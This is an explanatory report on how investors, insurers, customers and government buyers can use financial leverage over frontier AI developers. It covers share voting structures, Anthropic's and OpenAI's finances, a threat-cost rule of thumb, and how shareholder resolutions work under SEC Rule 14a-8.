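# Investor, insurer and government-purchaser leverage over frontier AI developers

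## Who funds, insures and buys from frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few others. To different degrees, they need insurance against lawsuits, customers (some of them governments) and outside capital to pay for computing. Investors, insurers and customers can each set conditions or withdraw. People worried about harm from advanced AI have therefore looked to investors, insurers and government purchasing offices to change how the developers behave.

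Political scientists call this kind of pressure leverage politics. *Activists beyond Borders* (Keck and Sikkink, 1998), a study of international networks of campaigners on issues such as human rights and the environment, describes it as a tactic in which a weak group gets a stronger one to act where it could not act itself. The book distinguishes material from moral leverage. Material leverage ties the campaigners' issue to something the target wants, usually money or goods, but sometimes votes in an international organisation or a prestigious post. Human rights groups in the United States, for example, had no foreign aid of their own to withhold, so they used evidence of abuses to persuade policymakers to cut military and economic aid to the governments responsible. Moral leverage shames the target by exposing its conduct to public scrutiny, and relies on the target caring about its reputation.

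AI campaigners also seldom have investments or contracts that companies such as OpenAI and Google would mind losing, so they have to persuade those who do to challenge the companies. Some buy a small shareholding, which gives them a right to speak but almost no capital to withhold. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), an article by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser (a firm that recommends to investors how to vote), describes one example. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, put a resolution to shareholders at Alphabet and Meta asking each company to assess the risk that improper use of outside data in AI poses to "operations and finances, and to public welfare". The resolution lists finances before public welfare, presumably because the people who would have to vote for it manage other people's savings.

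Material and reputational leverage are sometimes hard to tell apart. Most shareholder resolutions in the United States are advisory, so a board may ignore even a majority vote. A ten per cent vote against management takes nothing away from the company, and any effect it has comes through embarrassment. The leverage becomes material when those investors go on to vote out a director or refuse to buy the next issue of shares. Bad publicity can also lose a company money, as when a customer cancels a contract because of a newspaper report.

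### What each group can grant or refuse

A share is a slice of ownership in a company. It entitles the holder to part of any profit the company distributes and, usually, to a vote at the annual meeting, where shareholders elect directors and decide on resolutions. Shareholders can therefore give or refuse money when the company sells new shares, and give or refuse their votes afterwards. Trading existing shares on the stock exchange neither gives the company cash nor takes any away, which matters when people propose to punish a developer by selling its shares.

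Many technology founders hold shares with ten votes each, while shares sold to the public have one vote, an arrangement called a dual-class structure. According to Glass Lewis, the founders of Alphabet and Meta own less than 20% of their companies' economic value but cast most of the votes. In 2026 a proposal to give every Meta share one vote failed, with 26.5% of the votes in favour. Founder shares carried 60.8% of the votes, which left 39.2% for everyone else. If the founder voted against the proposal and all other shareholders voted, about two thirds of those other votes (26.5 out of 39.2) supported it.

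Most savers never cast such votes themselves. An asset owner, such as a pension fund, has the money; an asset manager, such as BlackRock, invests it for a fee and often does the voting. The two may want different things. When SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes xAI, prepared for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, three of the largest US public pension funds objected to how much control its chief executive, Elon Musk, would keep, as Tech Times' *SpaceX Files for the Largest IPO Ever* (2026) reported. Pension funds can decline to buy, at least with the money that they or their managers invest by choice. Index funds cannot, because they copy a fixed list of shares. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) reported that $5.79 trillion follows the indices of one compiler, MSCI, and that those funds had to buy SpaceX within ten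 trading days whether or not their holders wanted to. An index fund's manager can still vote and talk to the company, but cannot refuse to buy its shares.

An insurer charges a premium and agrees to pay for certain losses up to a policy limit. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a software company pays $200,000 a year for liability insurance, which covers claims by other people, with a limit of $10 million. If a court orders the company to pay a customer $14 million, the insurer pays $10 million and the company pays the other $4 million. Policies can also contain exclusions, which are terms that remove a named kind of loss from the cover. If this policy excludes losses that an AI system causes, and an AI system caused the customer's loss, the company pays the full $14 million.

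An insurer can refuse cover or attach conditions to it, such as seeing safety test results before it quotes a price. Its decision can also affect a developer through the developer's customers. A hospital whose insurer has excluded AI losses has a reason to hesitate before buying a model, even if the developer has no insurance problem of its own. Developers already face large claims. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy organisations alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Whether a liability insurer would have to pay for such a claim depends on the wording of the policy, and insurers commonly exclude harm that the policyholder intended.

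A government agency can refuse to buy a developer's AI, or it can make the sale conditional on contract clauses about testing or security. Developers also set use limits, which are restrictions on what customers may do with their models, either written into contracts or built into the models. A government that dislikes these limits can use its purchasing power to loosen them, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over such limits. Material leverage can therefore push developers toward more caution or less, and shareholders can press for speed as easily as for care.

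### Which developers have public shareholders

At the start of December 2026, OpenAI was the only large American frontier developer that was still private. A year earlier, Anthropic and xAI had been private too. xAI, the Musk-founded maker of the Grok models, merged into SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June. Anthropic went public on 19 November in an $81.3 billion offering, the largest on record according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

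| Developer | Where its shares trade | Votes in founders' hands |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nasdaq since 2004, now as Alphabet | 52.9% |
| Meta | Nasdaq since 2012 | 60.8% |
| Microsoft | Nasdaq since 1986 | No special class of share |
| Amazon | Nasdaq since 1997 | No special class of share |
| xAI | Nasdaq since June 2026, as part of SpaceX | 85.1% (Musk) |
| Anthropic | Nasdaq since November 2026 | 50.1% (seven co-founders jointly) |
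| OpenAI | Private; listing planned for the first half of 2027 | No public vote |

The percentages for Alphabet and Meta are Glass Lewis' figures at the 2026 annual meetings. Musk's comes from the SpaceX prospectus, as reported in Fox Business' *SpaceX moves to launch highly anticipated IPO* (2026). The figure for Anthropic's founders comes from The Tech Portal.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were large companies long before frontier AI, and most of their shareholders invest in them for their advertising, software, cloud computing or retail businesses. An investor with strong views about AI risk has to raise them with a company that has many other businesses. Outside shareholders could in principle win a vote at Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder holds a majority, but at Alphabet and Meta they would need the founders' support.

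Several of these companies also fund their rivals. Microsoft trains its own models and has invested in OpenAI since 2019. The Tech Portal reported that Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Alphabet and Microsoft were among the buyers in a separate $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares alongside the listing. Many of these investors also want Anthropic as a customer. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) describes a deal in which Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud service. Even SpaceX, which competes directly with Anthropic through xAI, rents it computing capacity, for $1.25 billion a month over three years according to Straight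 Arrow's *SpaceX IPO filing shows big AI hopes and steep losses*.

An investor that also supplies a developer's computing has a great deal of leverage but a conflict of interest, because a developer that slowed its training on safety grounds would probably buy less computing. These stakes also give campaigners a second way to put pressure on developers. For example, a shareholder of Amazon can ask Amazon what it expects of Anthropic.

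SpaceX is the hardest of the listed companies for outsiders to influence. Musk holds 85.1% of the votes, so he would win any ordinary ballot even if every other shareholder opposed him. The pension funds objected in mid-May 2026, before SpaceX published its prospectus, but the prospectus left him with that majority. A merger may still change the voting structure. According to Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*, SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, had appointed directors to negotiate one by late November. Its terms would determine voting rights in the combined company.

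Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its co-founders or the independent trust that elects most of its board. The company deliberately chose this structure, which a Reuters report carried by KSL described as insulating it from investor pressure so that it could pursue what it says is best for humanity. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." People who trust Anthropic's management have reason to welcome this, since investors impatient for returns cannot force it to hurry, but investors who think it is moving too fast cannot force it to slow down either.

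OpenAI still raises money in private rounds, in which a fairly small number of large investors negotiate directly with the company. In June 2026 it applied to list its shares, intending to do so within the year, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). That month OpenAI also tried to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Too few investors came forward, and by 1 December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had not closed the round, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Some investors pointed to OpenAI's operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, against $567 million at Anthropic, and doubted that the two companies should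 be worth nearly the same.

### What would count as success

Those investors refused to give OpenAI something it wanted on the terms offered, and got better terms. That is material leverage, but as far as the Financial Times' account shows, they used it over price and losses, not AI risk. The narrower question for the levers considered here is whether anyone who held the money got a developer to do something about AI risk that it would not otherwise have done.

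If a developer changes its conduct after an investor or an agency asks it to, that is not enough to show that the request caused the change. Developers also act on risk because a law requires it, something has gone wrong, a competitor has moved first, or the people in charge believe in it. On 12 September 2026, more than two months before the public could buy shares in Anthropic, Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. If Anthropic holds back a model next year, it will therefore be hard to show that its new shareholders caused the decision.

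Cases of leverage are more convincing when a specific investor, insurer or buyer asked for a specific change, the developer had something significant to lose, and there is a record that it had previously refused. The record of refusal matters most because it rules out that the developer was going to make the change anyway. Such records are hard to find, since large investors and insurers mostly deal with companies in private. The kind of change also matters. Delaying a release or letting outsiders test a model before it goes on sale changes how much risk the public bears. A new web page about responsible AI may change nothing, unless it gives somebody the information they need to press for more.

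## Estimating how much a developer needs the money

Anyone planning to use one of these levers should first estimate how much the developer would lose by refusing. The size of the deal alone can mislead, because a $1 billion investment matters far more to a company with no other offers than to one that is turning investors away.

### When a threat is large enough

A simple condition helps with the estimate. It is a rule of thumb devised for this subject, not an established result in economics. A threat works when

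p × L > C

where L is the money the developer would lose after replacing whatever it can, p is how likely the developer thinks it is that the other side will go through with the threat, and C is what it would cost the developer to comply.

Suppose a customer that spends $100 million a year says it will leave unless a developer lets outside experts test its next model before release (the figures are invented). The developer expects to recover $60 million of that from other buyers, so its loss, L, would be $40 million. If it thinks there is an even chance that the customer means it, p is 0.5 and p × L is $20 million. The developer would agree to testing that costs $5 million, but not to a delay that costs $50 million.

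Suppose a developer wants to raise $30 billion and has offers of $45 billion. An investor who had planned to put in $1 billion says it will stay out unless the company improves its safety testing. The company can sell those shares to someone else, so L is close to zero even if the investor means it. If the round were short of buyers, L would be larger but still less than $1 billion, because the company would keep the unsold shares. Its loss would be the cost of doing without the money or of raising it on worse terms.

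A well-known investor's refusal can sometimes cost a company more than the investor would have put in. If the refusal makes other investors nervous, and the company has to cut its share price by 5% to raise the same $30 billion, it has to issue about $1.6 billion more in shares (valued at the old price) than it had planned.

The party making the threat must also be able to bear its own loss. If an investor would have to lose a large part of its own savings to hurt the developer, the developer will probably notice, and p will be low.

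C depends on the request, and it can be very large. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside the company) on its own, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also read its business plan as depending on using AI to build better AI, and on the claim that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. If its managers believe that, then asking them to stop automating AI research means asking them to risk most of the company's value, which is more than any single customer or investor can threaten to take away.

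C would be much lower if rivals had to make the same change, because no developer could then win customers by refusing. An investor with stakes in several developers, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Anthropic, could ask each of them for the same change.

The condition leaves out managers' motives other than money, and nobody outside the company can observe p. The condition is most useful for spotting threats that would fail even if the developer believed them.

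### Alphabet and OpenAI

Alphabet hardly needs outside investors. In 2025 its operating cash flow, the cash its business brought in after running costs, was $164.7 billion. That was enough to cover the $91.4 billion it spent on data centres and other capital projects, with $73.3 billion left over. Alphabet has since planned much heavier spending, which may use up that surplus, but a company with so much cash coming in can usually borrow the rest cheaply. A shareholder therefore probably gains little leverage by threatening not to buy new Alphabet shares.

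OpenAI is much more exposed. It has reportedly forecast that it will spend about $280 billion more than it brings in by 2030, and it has to raise that money from investors or lenders. The cut in its asking price shows what that dependence can cost. To raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would have to sell 1.6% of the company, compared with about 1.4% at the $1.4 trillion it first wanted. The extra stake is worth roughly $2 billion.

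Together, the reluctant investors imposed a loss of about that size. If they had asked instead for a safety measure costing, say, $100 million, rather than a lower price, OpenAI would have had a strong financial reason to agree.

### What Anthropic has and what it owes

Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It made an operating loss in the third quarter, which the company attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its operations still brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the nine months, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra.

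Sacra's breakdown, taken from the amended prospectus of 2 November, gives the clearest account of Anthropic's reserves. On 30 September the company had $95.6 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, a total of $131.9 billion. It could also borrow $14.8 billion under existing credit agreements. Figures drawn from the October prospectus vary. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, Mowshowitz counted $131 billion, and *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) gave about $132 billion at the end of June. A figure much lower than $131.9 billion may leave out some of the investments, and a higher one may include the credit.

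Mowshowitz put the total Anthropic had raised until then at $141 billion, so it still had most of its investors' money. It then raised far more in November. The table compares those sums, before fees, with what Anthropic has promised to pay, almost all of it for computing.

| Anthropic's money and commitments | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September 2026 | 131.9 |
| Raised for the company in the public offering | 79.4 |
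| Raised in the private sale alongside it | 26.0 |
| **Total available** | **237.3** |
| Commitments due in the 12 months after 30 September | 70.7 |
| Commitments expected before 2031 | 447.5 |
| **All commitments** | **900.9** |

The total commitments and the amount due within 12 months come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The slightly older figure for the years before 2031 comes from The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Earlier estimates of about $800 billion, such as Muppidi and Hirsch's $807 billion, came from the October version of the prospectus.

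Anthropic could pay the next year's commitments more than three times over without selling another share. An investor's refusal to buy more shares during that year is therefore a weak threat, and the company has also found investors easy to replace. Its $65 billion private round in May 2026 had six co-leaders and 18 other significant investors, according to the announcement published by GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and one of the investors. In November Anthropic priced its public shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78.

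Refusing to invest could become a more serious threat later. The commitments due before 2031 are nearly twice the money available, so Anthropic will have to get the rest from customers, lenders or new shareholders. Tully calculated that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in its seven main infrastructure contracts, so it must pay even if it does not use the computers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered the capacity. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue was about $68 billion a year.

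Anthropic's revenue may grow quickly enough to cover the gap, but its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), Kai Williams considers the possibility that demand for the company's coding tool and other products is close to its limit. If so, Anthropic could struggle to pay, which would give investors bargaining power.

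Lenders could also affect Anthropic without lending to it. The Standard reported that the amended prospectus includes a warning that the company may not get all the computing it has ordered if its partners cannot raise money to buy chips. A bank that refuses to finance a data centre could therefore slow the developer that planned to rent it.

### Customers, governments and cloud suppliers

Businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Futurum Group's June 2026 *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Sacra's figures from the prospectus show that about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue in the 12 months to September, and around 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. A consumer boycott would have to be huge to matter as much as a few hundred purchasing managers deciding to stop buying.

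Those businesses can leave fairly easily. Muppidi and Hirsch reported that many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. At the end of September Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the third quarter. A finance chief quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) said nobody could make a "three- or five-year bet" on one AI supplier, because a competitor might overtake it. Sacra reported that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Spellbook's reason was commercial, but a customer worried about safety could do the same.

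Five customers, whom Anthropic did not name, supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. None supplied more than 10%. Whether these customers could force a change depends on what they ask for. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue over the same period, or about $2 billion. If one of the five largest customers demanded that Anthropic cut off all those rule-breakers, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion by refusing and $2 billion by agreeing, even if it were certain that the customer would leave and could not replace any of its spending. If two of the five made the demand together, losing both would cost $3.3 billion, and the threat would work if Anthropic thought there was more than about a 60% chance that both would leave.

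Anthropic could probably replace part of that revenue. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic's statement that demand from customers "exceeds available compute", so when one large customer leaves, Anthropic can sell the computing time to others, much as it could replace an investor in the oversubscribed funding round. Corporate customers will have more leverage if demand slows and Anthropic is paying for idle computers.

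Judging by the best-known contract, governments buy much less. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, about what Anthropic earned every 26 hours in the third quarter. Based on that sum alone, the Pentagon had far less leverage than any of the five largest customers. But a government can also tell its contractors to stop using a developer's products, and L then includes what those contractors were spending. A government can often bear the consequences of carrying out the threat because it does not have to make a profit, although an agency that gives up a model it relies on may find its own work harder.

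Cloud suppliers could do the most damage, since Anthropic can neither train models nor serve customers without computers. But a threat by Amazon or Google to cut Anthropic off is hard to believe, because either company would lose revenue and damage its own investment. Amazon and Google own large non-voting stakes in Anthropic (14.7% and 13.7% after the listing). Amazon's cloud contract with Anthropic is worth about $110 billion and runs until 2036, and Google's is worth about $121.3 billion. Amazon also sells Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to its own cloud customers (Fortune, 2026). The two companies might still use smaller threats, for example over who gets the next batch of chips.

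SpaceX is a competitor, so it has less to lose. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either side can leave the contract with 90 days' notice, and Muppidi and Hirsch add that this right starts in 2027. The rent of $1.25 billion a month equals more than a third of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. Anthropic could rent replacements, but computing at short notice is expensive, as its third-quarter loss showed.

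Anthropic could also protect its sales by moving computers from research to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. Most of the harm would then fall on the development of new models, as people who want slower AI progress would hope. But the pressure would also help SpaceX's own AI business, so a safety demand would be hard to tell from an attempt to hold back a rival.

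Large corporate customers and cloud suppliers have more financial leverage over Anthropic than governments do, though governments can make up some of the difference with their legal powers.

### Deciding whether a lever worked

A threat may satisfy the condition without being the reason a developer changed its conduct. Evidence that the leverage worked must include a specific request, a record of refusal, and dates showing that the request came before the change. The developer must also have made the change, not just said that it might.

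Laws, accidents, competitors, the managers' own beliefs or staff threatening to resign could also have caused the change. Comparing the developer with others that nobody pressed helps narrow these down. If they all made the same change in the same month, a new law or a shared scare is a likelier cause than one investor's letter. If only the developer under pressure changed, and it had refused before, the case that the pressure worked is much stronger. If the evidence does not settle the matter, the effect is unproven, though the pressure may still have worked.

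The Standard reported that Anthropic, in its amended prospectus, said it was considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing AI risks, that would require a human to review decisions in some research and development. Investors may have influenced this, since Anthropic disclosed it less than three weeks before its shares began trading. But the report mentions no investor who had asked for the change, and Anthropic was only considering it.

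There is also a good rival explanation. Rijo reported that in the same amendment Anthropic said it might "imminently" reach the point at which, by the policy's own definition, AI was dramatically speeding up progress. That would be a reason to add human review even if the company had no investors. The verdict could change if Anthropic adopts the rule and an investor then produces a letter, dated before November, asking for it.

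## Filing a shareholder resolution

A shareholder resolution costs very little to file. Anyone who has owned $2,000 worth of Alphabet shares for three years can put a written request to the company's other voting shareholders. This right comes from Rule 14a-8, a regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets. The rule requires listed companies to include qualifying resolutions in the proxy statement, which tells shareholders what they will vote on at a meeting, and on the proxy card, where they mark their votes.

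The rule still applied at the start of December 2026, but the SEC had stopped settling disputes about it and had proposed to abolish it.

### Who can file, and when

The SEC's *Shareholder proposals* rule requires a filer to have continuously held at least $2,000 of voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one year. Shareholders cannot combine their shares to reach the minimum. Filers must also prove their holding, usually with a letter from their bank or broker, and promise to keep the shares until the meeting.

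Under these waiting periods, someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading cannot file before November 2027 with $25,000 of shares, or before November 2029 with $2,000. For someone who bought SpaceX shares at its listing, the dates are June 2027 and June 2029.

Each person may file one resolution per meeting, and it may not exceed 500 words, including the argument for it. The company must receive it at least 120 days before the anniversary of its last proxy statement. Alphabet issued its 2026 proxy statement on 24 April, which would make the deadline for 2027 25 December 2026. Companies usually print the exact date in the proxy statement, and a filer should rely on that date. A company that finds a fault in the paperwork has 14 days to tell the filer, who then has 14 days to correct it, but a missed filing deadline cannot be corrected.

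### Why filers ask for reports

Suppose a shareholder thinks Alphabet is taking too many risks with its most advanced models. The most direct resolution would order the company not to train a more capable model until outside experts had judged it safe. Alphabet could almost certainly refuse to print this. State law generally gives the board, not the shareholders, the power to manage a company, and Rule 14a-8 lets a company leave out a resolution that is not a proper subject for shareholders under state law. Most resolutions therefore "request" or "recommend" action.

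A request to stop training would avoid that problem but still run into the rule's exclusion for "ordinary business operations", since deciding which products to develop is a basic task of management. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) recounts how Dow Chemical used this argument against a resolution asking it to stop making napalm for the Vietnam War. Dow also argued that the filers' purpose was political. SEC staff let Dow omit the resolution without saying which argument had persuaded them. The filers took the case to a federal appeals court, but the Supreme Court later vacated that court's 1970 decision as moot.

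A request for information is easier to defend. The filer might write:

> Resolved: Shareholders request that the board publish, within one year and at reasonable cost, a report on how it oversees the risk of severe harm from the company's most advanced AI models. The report should explain which directors receive safety test results, whether they receive them before a model's release, and who has the authority to delay a release. The report may leave out confidential information.

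This takes 68 words, which leaves about 430 for the supporting argument.

Because the draft is a request, the state-law exclusion is unlikely to defeat it. Under a note in the rule, the SEC assumes a request is proper unless the company shows otherwise. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, cast some doubt on this in October 2025, when he expressed "high confidence" that his staff would let companies leave out non-binding resolutions if a lawyer gave an opinion that they were improper under Delaware law. No company had tried this when *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the year's resolutions. Delaware's courts have never decided whether such resolutions are proper.

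The ordinary business exclusion is the greater danger. Asking for a report does not avoid it, because since 1983 the SEC has looked at the report's subject. A report on how Alphabet chooses its office suppliers would still be ordinary business. A resolution can avoid exclusion if it raises a policy question important enough to go beyond day-to-day management, and under staff guidance from February 2025 the question has to be important to the particular company. Alphabet would find it hard to argue that advanced AI is unimportant to its business. It could also argue that a resolution tries to micromanage it, so the draft does not prescribe tests or dates for a model's release.

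Alphabet might also reply that it has "substantially implemented" the request. Google has published a safety framework for its most advanced models since 2024, and proxy statements normally describe what each board committee does. The filer should read these documents first and ask only for what is missing. For example, if the company already names the directors responsible for AI, the resolution should instead ask whether those directors see test results before a release.

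The rule contains ten other grounds for leaving out a resolution. The examples in the table are invented.

| Ground for leaving out a resolution | How a resolution about AI might fall under it |
|---|---|
| Would make the company break the law | It asks for the publication of customers' private data |
| Contains false or misleading statements | It blames a model for a death without evidence |
| Pursues a personal grievance | The filer is suing the company over the same matter |
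| Concerns under 5% of assets, earnings and sales, and is not otherwise significant | It asks a supermarket chain about a small chatbot trial |
| Is beyond the company's power | It asks Alphabet to stop Meta from training a model |
| Interferes with director elections | It questions the competence of a director standing for re-election |
| Conflicts with the company's own proposal | The board has put the opposite proposal on the ballot |
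| Duplicates another resolution | Another shareholder filed the same request first |
| Won too few votes before | The company put a similar resolution to a vote last year and it won 3% |
| Sets a specific dividend | It asks for a dividend cut of a stated amount to fund safety research |

Zepralka and colleagues note that resolutions asking a company to assess a risk are generally harder for the company to exclude than those prescribing a result. Shareholders also seem to prefer them. In 2026, shareholders gave very little support to requests that told boards how to organise their oversight of AI. Glass Lewis attributed this to a reluctance to override directors who had made no clear mistake.

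The cost of complying, C in the condition above, is also low for a report, so even a modest threat may be enough. But the report helps only if somebody uses it, for example to vote against a director who turns out not to have seen the test results.

### Negotiation and withdrawal

The rule requires every filer to offer times to meet with the company 10 to 30 days after filing. The company can then promise some of what the filer wants in exchange for the filer withdrawing the resolution before shareholders vote. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) counted 627 resolutions in the 2026 season, of which 398 went to a vote. Companies excluded some of the rest, and filers withdrew others.

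The SEC regards this kind of bargaining as a misuse of the rule. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026) summarises the SEC's argument that the rule was originally meant to let shareholders consider each other's proposals, but high withdrawal rates suggest that many people file to win a concession. For a campaigner, though, a concession may be worth more than a vote that the board can ignore. A filer who settles should get the promise in writing, with a date, so that the company can't quietly drop it.

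### The vote and filing again

If the company wants to leave the resolution out, it must send its reasons to the SEC and the filer at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement. The company has the burden of showing that an exclusion applies. If it prints the resolution, it usually adds a statement opposing it, and must give the filer a copy at least 30 days before filing the final proxy statement. The filer or a representative must present the resolution at the meeting. If neither attends and there is no good reason, the company can refuse all the filer's resolutions for the next two calendar years.

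Shareholders can resubmit a losing resolution if it won at least 5% of the votes cast the first time, 15% the second time, or 25% the third or any later time. If it fell short, the company can refuse resolutions on substantially the same subject until the vote is more than three calendar years old.

The founders' votes count towards these totals, so the levels are much harder to reach at companies with dual-class shares. The table shows what share of the other votes a resolution would need if the founders opposed it and every other shareholder voted.

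| Company | Needed after first vote | After second vote | After third or later vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Alphabet | 11% | 32% | 53% |
| Meta | 13% | 38% | 64% |
| SpaceX | 34% | Impossible | Impossible |

At SpaceX, shareholders other than Musk hold only 14.9% of the votes, so a resolution he opposes cannot reach 15%. It would go to a vote twice, and its filers would then have to wait three years before refiling.

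This limit may already affect AI resolutions. The National Legal and Policy Center's request about outside data in AI won about 10% at Meta and 12% at Alphabet in both 2025 and 2026. Because the 2026 votes were at least its second at each company, both companies could leave it out in 2027.

### How the SEC stopped settling disputes

For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a resolution would ask SEC staff for a "no-action letter", a statement that the staff would not recommend enforcement against the company for doing so. The filer could argue back. The letters were not legally binding, but both sides generally treated them as final, so disputes seldom went to court.

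On 17 November 2025 the SEC staff, citing their workload after a government shutdown, announced that they would give no view on companies' grounds for leaving out a resolution, except state law. A company could still get a letter saying that the SEC had no objection just by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the resolution out. Zepralka and colleagues counted about 191 notices from companies planning to leave out resolutions in the 2026 season. The staff answered 158 with "no objection" letters, and companies withdrew another 18.

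Amazon's record shows how the change could affect filers. In 2025 it sought to leave out 12 resolutions. SEC staff agreed with it on five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 it sought to leave out seven, and none went to a vote. At the 2025 rate of one in three, shareholders would have voted on two or three of the seven. Those seven may have been weaker than the 12 from 2025, but Glass Lewis thought the lack of SEC review had a significant effect.

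Other companies did not follow Amazon's example. A&O Shearman found no evidence of unusually aggressive exclusions across the market, and Zepralka and colleagues thought that fear of lawsuits had made companies careful. Filers brought six lawsuits over exclusions, though such cases had been rare for the previous half century. Three were settled, one went in the filer's favor, and two went essentially in the companies' favor, although one of those was still pending in November. In one of the settled cases, several New York pension funds sued AT&T for leaving out a resolution on workforce diversity data, and AT&T soon agreed to print it.

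A pension fund can afford a lawsuit much more easily than someone with $2,000 of shares. Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues argue in *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, a petition from investor groups, that companies left out small holders' resolutions because those holders were less likely to sue. They also say that AI resolutions suffered because there was no staff guidance on the subject. Zepralka and colleagues found that on average about 90% of AI resolutions had gone to a vote each year since 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the second claim. With an average that high, the share could have fallen somewhat in 2026 but not collapsed.

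On 14 August 2026, SEC staff stopped sending "no objection" letters and giving views on state law. According to *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026), this made little practical difference because the letters had not involved any review of the company's reasoning. Companies must still file their reasons for excluding a resolution 80 days ahead. A shareholder who filed a resolution and disagrees with its exclusion now has to sue or persuade other shareholders to complain.

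### The proposal to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder resolutions to state law and companies' own governing documents. The public could comment until 20 November, and the SEC had not taken a final vote by 1 December. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), thought approval likely because Republican presidents had appointed all the current commissioners, but expected opponents to sue. A&O Shearman expected the present rule to apply in the 2027 season, with SEC staff still giving no views.

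The SEC mainly argues that it never had the authority to make the rule. Congress gave the agency power in 1934 to regulate how companies ask shareholders for their votes, but the SEC now says that what shareholders may vote on is up to the states. Opponents can point to SEC v. Transamerica, a 1947 case in which a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's authority. ESG Dive quotes Atkins as responding to the rule's long history by saying that "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority."

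The SEC also argues that the rule costs too much. It estimates that abolishing it would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per resolution. That $49,000 is trivial for the developers, roughly what Alphabet's operations brought in every nine seconds in 2025, but it matters more to small companies. James McRitchie, a shareholder advocate, complains that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie 2026) cites research that associates passing a governance resolution with an abnormal return of 1.3% on the company's shares. This is weak evidence for keeping AI resolutions, because none that shareholders had voted on by mid-2026 had passed.

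Atkins has also complained that activists use annual meetings for political and social debates with little bearing on investors' returns. In support, the SEC points out that few resolutions win a majority. At companies that founders control, however, a failed vote is weak evidence of what other investors want. The petitioners add that resolutions can bring up risks that managers would rather not discuss.

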